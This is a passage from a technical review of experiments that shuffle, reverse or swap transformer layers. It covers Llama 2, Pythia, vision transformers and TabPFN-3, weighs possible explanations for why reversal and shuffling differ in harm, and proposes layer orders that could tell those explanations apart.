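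Readings from early layers are also noisy, and a common country or city can appear in them by chance. When the researchers kept only the 10% of readings most similar to the question, the four-fact gap in Llama 3 8B shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter.

A model also doesn't necessarily use an answer that can be read from its layers. Liu and colleagues disturbed the residual stream at particular layers and tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J-6B, the weaker of their two models, disturbing early layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than disturbing the subject. In Llama 3 8B, it had a much smaller effect. The early answer may therefore matter little in the stronger model, though neither model is large.

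The results count against a strict pipeline of facts. They are much weaker evidence against an overall direction, because facts can become readable out of logical order while the layers still depend on running in a certain order. Liu and colleagues' own explanation includes a direction. They propose that feed-forward sublayers in early layers recall many related facts at once, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the relevant ones.

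### Does the direction come from the architecture?

Before training, the layers of a standard transformer have the same structure, and their weights are random, so on average no order is better than any other. Any advantage of one order of whole layers must therefore develop during training. The architecture could still make some kinds of computation easier early in the stack and others easier late.

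In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) arranged 16 attention and 16 feed-forward sublayers in 20 random orders and trained each arrangement from scratch as a language model. The usual alternating arrangement averaged a perplexity of 18.65 over five training runs. The random arrangements ranged from 18.19 to 20.74, and seven of the 20 did at least as well as that average.

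The better arrangements tended to have more attention sublayers in the first half and more feed-forward sublayers in the second. Press and colleagues then moved six attention sublayers to the bottom and six feed-forward sublayers to the top, and alternated the rest in between. This lowered average perplexity to 17.98. They had no good explanation for this, and the same change had no significant effect on machine translation.

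The architecture seems to slightly favour one direction, at least for predicting text. But every random arrangement could be trained into a working model, which suggests that a transformer can adapt to many orders as long as the order stays fixed.

In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) further trained vision transformers, which classify images, using a new random layer order for each batch. The table shows their accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, where guessing would score 0.1%.

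| Model | Further training | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Fixed order | 82.6% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random orders | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B | Fixed order | 81.2% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | Random orders | 76.6% | 66.6% |

Freiberger and colleagues shuffled the entire stack, including the sensitive first and last layers, so the fall to 0.1% is weak evidence about the middle layers alone. It does not necessarily conflict with Llama 2's gradual decline.

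Training with random orders removed most of the dependence on order but lowered accuracy in the original order by 5 to 7 percentage points. The models were still 10 to 12 points more accurate in that order than in a random one. Freiberger and colleagues think this is because the models had first learned in a fixed order. Training from scratch with random orders would show whether an overall direction can develop without a fixed order.

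They also measured how much each layer of ViT-B/16 added to the vector the model uses to classify the image. After training with random orders, layers often added most when they ran near their original position and less when they ran far from it. In the ordinary model, the amount a layer added hardly depended on its position. The retrained model therefore seems to tolerate a wrong order partly because layers that are out of place contribute less, which would leave much of the original direction intact.

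A layer apparently gets most of the information it needs to adapt to its position from the residual stream. Giving each layer its current position as an input raised accuracy with the layers in random order only from 62.8% to 63.6% in ViT-B/16, and lowered it slightly in DeiT-B.

### When the model can choose the order

Unlike these models, the language model that Rahmani and colleagues built never had a fixed order for its middle layers. At each step, a small component called a router selects the next layer from a shared library, and it can repeat or skip layers. If order made no difference, we would expect the router to use each layer about equally often at every depth.

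In a model with a billion weights and eight library layers for eight steps, the router mostly used each layer at a few neighbouring steps, though it used some across a wider range. Similarly, in a smaller model with 24 layers for 16 steps, some layers ran mainly early or mainly late, and others ran throughout.

This suggests that layers come to specialise by depth even when they aren't forced into a fixed sequence, though the model's design may encourage this. The first and last four layers run in a fixed order, so the middle layers always receive one kind of stream and must output another. The model also learns a separate rescaling of each sublayer's input for each step, which gives every layer information about its depth. In addition, each pattern comes from a single trained model.

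Other results from the same architecture are evidence against a single layer order that suits every input. When Rahmani and colleagues trained a model on ten languages, the router ran many of the same layers in different orders for different languages, though the orders were similar for languages that use the Latin alphabet. They also trained a model to solve mazes with five search strategies. Forcing the router to follow the typical path for one strategy made the model use that strategy nearly every time.

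A path determines which layers run, how strongly each one contributes, and their order, so the order alone may not explain the change of strategy. Still, the best sequence in these models depends on the input. An ordinary transformer has to use one sequence for every input, and its direction may be a compromise among orders suited to different inputs.

### When in training a direction appears

Two studies from 2026 follow layers during training, but neither shows when their order begins to matter. In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026), "depth ordering" means a ranking of layers by how many of the model's predictions change when it skips them, not the order in which the layers run.

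They tracked this ranking in five models from three families, at five points between roughly 10% and 100% of the training they examined. Rankings from consecutive points were very similar, with a median correlation of 0.91. Between the first and last points the median was 0.68, so these models already had a recognisable pattern of more and less important layers about a tenth of the way through that training. The effect of skipping particular layers still often changed considerably between those two points.

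A stable ranking of layers by importance is only indirect evidence about direction, because a model in which any order worked equally well could also produce one. Two equally important layers can still need to run in a particular order, and layers can be swapped without changing the output even if their importance differs greatly.

The growing gap that Garcia found between the effects of copying and swapping layers in Pythia doesn't show when a preferred order began either. The gap could have grown because copying became more harmful while the effect of swapping stayed the same.

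Garcia also trained small models (152 million weights) from scratch on 2 billion tokens of text. In one, swapping neighbouring layers typically did about a third as much damage as copying, while swapping layers three places apart did slightly more damage than copying. A model can therefore become more tolerant of short swaps than long ones with fairly little training, although longer swaps also reverse the order of more pairs of layers.

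Shuffling and reversing the middle layers of the same model at many points in its training could show when an overall direction appears. The public Pythia release includes the intermediate checkpoints needed for this experiment, but no one appears to have published it.

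## Other explanations of the gap, and a model that breaks the pattern

Reversing a window of middle layers inverts the order of every pair of layers in it. It also moves layers further than a typical shuffle does, always puts the same two wrong layers at the window's edges, and runs the layers with the largest updates first. Its score comes from a single order, while the shuffling score for Llama 2 is an average over ten. Any of these differences could make reversal look worse than shuffling even if inversions themselves did no harm.

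### Distance moved

In training, each layer learns to work on the stream at one depth. The further a layer is moved from that depth, the less its input may resemble what it was trained on, regardless of which layers ran before it. Reversing 16 layers moves them a total of 128 positions, compared with about 85 for an average shuffle, so this explanation correctly predicts that reversal does more damage.

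Swapping two layers can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of inversions. Swapping layers d places apart inverts 2d − 1 pairs and moves the layers a total distance of 2d, so the two numbers always differ by one.

The size of the gap in Llama 2 may not help distinguish the effect of distance from that of inversions either. If long moves do disproportionate harm, a reasonable measure is the sum of the squared distances. This sum is 1,360 for a reversal and averages 680 for a shuffle, the same two-to-one ratio as for inversions.

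One reason for doubt is that the residual streams at Llama 2's middle layers all point in similar directions, so moving a layer far from its original position may not change its input much. But high overall similarity can hide small differences that a layer relies on.

### The wrong layers at the edges

In the trained order, layer 1 of the window receives the stream from the untouched layers below, and layer 16 passes it to the untouched layers above. Reversal always puts layer 16 at the bottom of the window and layer 1 at the top. If the connections at the window's two edges matter more than the order inside it, reversal is the worst possible case.

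The mismatch at the edges explains the gap better if the harm depends on how far the layer at each edge is from the one that belongs there. That distance is 15 places at both edges after a reversal, and 7.5 on average after a shuffle. If only the exact layer from training works at each edge, shuffling would do nearly as badly as reversal, because a shuffle puts layer 1 first only one time in 16 and gets both edges right only one time in 240.

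The residual stream limits the harm at the top edge of the window, because the layers above it receive all 16 updates, only one of which comes from layer 1. The bottom edge is more vulnerable because layer 16 computes its update without the 15 that preceded it in training, and the result then feeds into every other layer in the window.

### Large updates that come too early

If later layers write larger updates, reversing the order runs those layers while the residual stream is still short. Suppose that in the trained order an early layer adds an update of length 2 to a stream of length 10, and a late layer adds an update of length 6 to a stream of length 30. Each update is a fifth as long as the stream. If the late layer runs first and its update keeps its size, it adds an update of length 6 to a stream of length 10, which may turn the stream far from any direction the other layers received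 in training.

The update could well keep most of its size, because each sublayer normalizes its input. The update therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of the residual stream rather than its length.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the size of each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B, a newer and larger relative of Llama 2, on ten math word problems. The residual stream grew rapidly with depth, and the updates grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the updates stayed fairly level through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. So later layers tend to write larger updates, but in their original positions most of them change the stream proportionally less.

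Part of this pattern follows from the design. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that adding updates to the residual stream tends to lengthen it, unless the updates systematically point against it. Csordás and colleagues explain that before training, every sublayer's output has the same expected length, so later layers have relatively less influence. Training can compensate by enlarging later layers' weights, although most models train with a penalty on large weights.

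The imbalance also depends on the model's depth. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the average update was 0.54 times as long as the stream in 12-layer models, 0.29 to 0.37 times in models with 32 to 40 layers, and 0.18 times in 64-layer models. If Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, is typical, its updates are large enough that making some of them several times larger relative to the stream could do real harm.

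There is also evidence that a layer keeps some of its strength when it moves. After normalizing its input, a sublayer multiplies each entry by a learned weight. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that these weights grew with depth in 16 pretrained language models, and that about 99% of the dimensions followed the same trajectory. A late layer that runs first would therefore still multiply its normalized input by larger weights, which probably makes its update larger, though not necessarily in proportion.

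However, the size of an update also depends on the input. *SMELT* (2026) studies models that run the same layers twice. At all four model sizes tested, every layer wrote a larger update on the second pass, with the same weights. If layers write larger updates when their input comes from later in the computation, a late layer moved to the front might write a smaller update than usual, which would weaken the effect of reversal. But those models were trained to run their layers twice, and Llama 2 was not trained to run its layers out of order, so the result may not carry over.

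Park sorted the blocks of a shuffled network by update size, which he measured by running each block on the network's original input. Since the sorting worked well, the later blocks must have tended to write large updates even when nothing had run before them. This explanation requires that behavior, but the network has no normalization, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

A direct test would run the layers in reversed and shuffled orders, rescaling each layer's update so that its size relative to the residual stream is normal for its new position. If reversal then did no more harm than shuffling, large early updates would explain the gap. No one appears to have tried this. Another test could check whether updates grow more steeply in Pythia than in Llama 2, since Pythia was more sensitive to reordering.

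### One order against an average

Sun and colleagues averaged their results over ten random shuffles. This does not itself favour shuffling, because the mean of ten random orders is a fair estimate of the mean of all orders. But if each order had its own unpredictable effect, any particular order, including reversal, would do worse than average about half the time.

The gap appeared at many window widths, but these results are not independent, because a reversed window of 17 layers contains the reversed window of 15. BERT is a better check because its weights are entirely different, and reversal did worse there too. Still, if shuffling and reversal were equally likely to do worse, reversal would do worse in both models about a quarter of the time.

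The average score can also differ from a typical shuffle's score. Suppose eight shuffles score 0.2 and two score 0.9. Their average is 0.34, so a reversal that scores 0.25 looks worse than shuffling even though it beats eight of the ten shuffles. Drawing a new order for every run, as Calvo González and colleagues did, gives a steadier average but hides this spread.

The individual scores would allow a simple test. If reversal were no different from a random order, it would score worse than all of ten shuffles one time in eleven, and worse than all of 100 shuffles one time in 101.

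Some shuffles seem to be consistently worse than others. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) shuffled BERT's layers and then trained the model further on several tasks. A shuffle that did badly on one task tended to do badly on the others, so the differences were not just noise in the tests. This makes it risky to judge shuffling from only a few random orders. However, because the model was trained further after shuffling, these results don't show how a frozen model would behave.

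### Orders that would separate the explanations

The table compares several orders of 16 layers that score high on one measure and low on another. The last column adds the distance between the layer that runs first and the one that normally would to the same distance for the layer that runs last.

| Order of 16 layers | Inversions | Total displacement | Edge distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | 120 | 128 | 30 |
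| Four blocks of four in reverse order, each intact inside | 96 | 128 | 24 |
| Two halves exchanged, each intact inside | 64 | 128 | 16 |
| Random order, on average | 60 | 85 | 15 |
| Reversal only inside each block of four | 24 | 32 | 6 |
| Only layers 1 and 16 exchanged | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Layer 16 moved to the front | 15 | 30 | 16 |
| Layer 1 moved to the end | 15 | 30 | 16 |

Exchanging the two halves gives the order 9-10-…-16-1-2-…-8. This order inverts about as many pairs as an average shuffle but has the same total displacement as a full reversal. The contrast remains when the distances are squared, because they then sum to 1,024 for the exchanged halves, far above the 680 for an average shuffle.

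In the first five rows, the edge distance is exactly a quarter of the number of inversions, so these orders can't distinguish the effects of the two. Swapping only layers 1 and 16 can distinguish them, because it puts the same layers at the edges as a full reversal but inverts less than a quarter as many pairs.

| If the damage depends on | Exchanging the halves should do | Exchanging only layers 1 and 16 should do |
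|---|---|---|
| Inversions | About as much harm as a shuffle | Less harm than a shuffle |
| Distance moved | As much harm as a reversal | Less harm than a shuffle |
| The layers at the edges | About as much harm as a shuffle | As much harm as a reversal |
| Large early updates | Nearly as much harm as a reversal | Less harm than a reversal |

The last two orders in the first table offer a test of the effect of update size. Moving layer 16 to the front and moving layer 1 to the end score the same on all three measures. With layer 16 at the front, the other 15 layers all read a large update that they would normally never receive, while with layer 1 at the end they only miss a small one. If large early updates are the problem, moving layer 16 should do more harm. This test would need several windows, because the two layers also differ in ways other than update size.

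If the gap is due to chance, none of these predictions should hold consistently. The named orders would score within the range of ordinary shuffles, and their ranking would differ in another model.

### The closest experiments so far

No one appears to have run this full set of orders on one model. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues came closest in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025). They swapped blocks of one, two, four or eight consecutive layers in 24-layer language models with 1.7 billion weights, keeping the order inside each block. They tested the models on LAMBADA and on a synthetic task in which the model must give the value of a variable.

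In a conventionally trained model, swapping single layers did little harm except near the input. Accuracy fell quickly as the swapped blocks grew, and swapping blocks of eight in the middle reduced it to the level of guessing. If the two blocks are adjacent, this is the order with swapped halves, which keeps 14 of the window's 15 links. Nearly every layer then still runs directly after its usual predecessor, yet the model fails. This is strong evidence that the order of distant layers, or the distance they move, can matter even when adjacent layers stay together.

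However, the result doesn't separate the effect of inversions from the effect of how far layers move. Exchanging two neighbouring blocks of b layers inverts b² pairs and gives a total displacement of 2b², so both grow in proportion to b². Kapl and colleagues didn't shuffle or fully reverse the same 16 layers for comparison. A window of 16 also leaves only eight of the 24 layers in place, so some of the harm may come from moving layers near the sensitive ends.

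Reversing four consecutive layers gives the order 4-3-2-1, while swapping the first pair with the second gives 3-4-1-2. Both orders have a total displacement of 8, but the reversal has six inversions and the swap has four. In models that had grown during training, the reversal did far more harm than the swap. On its own, that result would favour inversions over distance as the explanation for the harm.

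But in these models, reversing four layers also did far more harm than exchanging two blocks of four, even though the exchange creates 16 inversions and a total displacement of 32. None of the counts in the table can explain this difference.

The reason is probably how these models were grown. Training began with a few layers and repeatedly inserted a copy of a four-layer block in the middle. The layers within each block took on different roles, which repeated from block to block. Swapping two blocks therefore replaces each layer with one that does a similar job, while reversing the layers puts the roles in the wrong order.

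The conventionally trained model tolerated reversing four layers fairly well if they were late in the stack. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changed what the following layers computed much less than skipping one in the first half. This may explain the tolerance, since an inverted pair late in the stack may do less damage than an early one. A plain count of inversions doesn't take position into account.

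### A model for tables that does better in reverse

*When Does Depth Help?*, released in October 2026, contains the one published result that goes against the pattern in Llama 2. The paper studies TabPFN-3, a transformer with 53 million weights that classifies the rows of a table. The model receives some rows with known classes and predicts the classes of the others without further training. Six blocks first turn each row into a vector of 512 numbers, and 24 layers then process these vectors. The researchers shuffled and reversed all 24 layers of the frozen model and tested it on 60 datasets.

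| Average over 60 datasets | Trained order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.806 | 0.650 | 0.682 |
| Late compression | 1.935 | 1.053 | 1.012 |

Layer order clearly matters in TabPFN-3, but reversing the middle layers did less damage than shuffling them. Shuffling lowered average accuracy by 15.6 percentage points, and reversal lowered it by 12.4. The trained order was more accurate than the shuffled order on 58 datasets and more accurate than the reversed order on 56.

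Late compression describes how the rows' vectors change through the stack. At each layer, the researchers counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variation between rows. In the trained order, this number rises at first and falls near the output. The compression score is the number's highest value divided by its final value, so a score of 1 means that the number never falls from its peak.

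By this measure, reversal did slightly more damage than shuffling, the opposite of the result for accuracy. But both scores were close to 1, the lowest possible, so the difference means little. Repeating a single layer in place of the 24 different ones also gave a score of about 1.05. Nearly any disturbance seems to remove the compression, so the score is a poor guide to which disturbance is worse.

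The paper compares each rearrangement only with the trained order and never tests shuffling against reversal. Reversal may have done better on most of the datasets, or a few datasets with large differences may have decided the average. The averages may also come from fewer than 60 independent datasets. If the trained order had more compression on all 60, the test used should give a p-value of roughly 10⁻¹¹, but the paper reports about 10⁻⁶, which is what 30 datasets would give.

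If the result holds, it is a problem for all four explanations, because each predicts that reversal should do more harm than shuffling. Reversing 24 layers creates 276 inversions and a total displacement of 288, while a shuffle averages 138 and 192. Reversal also puts the layers that moved farthest at both edges. It should cause large early updates too, because it runs the late layers first, and the vectors in TabPFN-3 normally move most near the output. In an analysis of rows whose predicted class had settled early, the last six of the 23 steps between layers accounted for 43.8% of the movement. The result fits better with chance, or with errors from different pairs of layers that cancel when every pair is inverted.

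### How TabPFN-3 differs from Llama 2

The paper refers to "a shuffled ordering" and doesn't give the number of shuffles. If there was only one, it may have been an unlucky draw, but that can explain the result only if something about the order besides its number of inversions also has a large effect. The number of inversions in a random order of 24 layers has a standard deviation of about 20, so a full reversal is almost seven standard deviations above the average. If inversions alone determined the damage, almost any shuffle would do less damage than reversal.

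One possible explanation for the gap is that the two experiments treated the ends of the stack differently. In Llama 2, the first and last few layers stayed in place for all but the widest windows, whereas the TabPFN-3 experiment moved its first and last layers along with the rest. The six blocks before TabPFN-3's 24 layers stayed in place, but the first of the 24 no longer received their output directly, and the last no longer fed the component that makes the prediction.

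Moving the first and last layers should hurt both reversal and shuffling, so it doesn't by itself explain why reversal did better. One possible reason is that these layers are similar to each other, as Zhao and colleagues suggested for BERT. Reversal would then put a reasonable substitute at each end, while a shuffle would usually put a middle layer there. An easy test of this guess would be to keep the first and last few layers in place and reorder only the others.

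The two models also produce answers differently. Llama 2 turns its final stream into probabilities for a fixed vocabulary. TabPFN-3 compares the vector of each unlabelled row with the vectors of the labelled rows. All these rows have passed through the same rearranged layers, and a distortion that affects them all in the same way might leave the comparisons largely intact. Reversal may cause more of this kind of distortion than shuffling does, but no one has measured this.

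TabPFN-3 also differs from Llama 2 when layers are skipped or repeated. On 72 datasets, its accuracy was 80.4% after the third layer and 87.4% after the last, so stopping after three layers lowered accuracy by 7 points. Reordering the full stack lowered it by 12 to 16 points, though on a different selection of datasets. Running layers in the wrong order therefore seems to be worse than skipping them in TabPFN-3, while in Llama 2 it was better. Repeating a single layer, the most harmful change in Llama 2, lowered TabPFN-3's accuracy by only 8.8 points on average over ten datasets, apparently less than either reordering.
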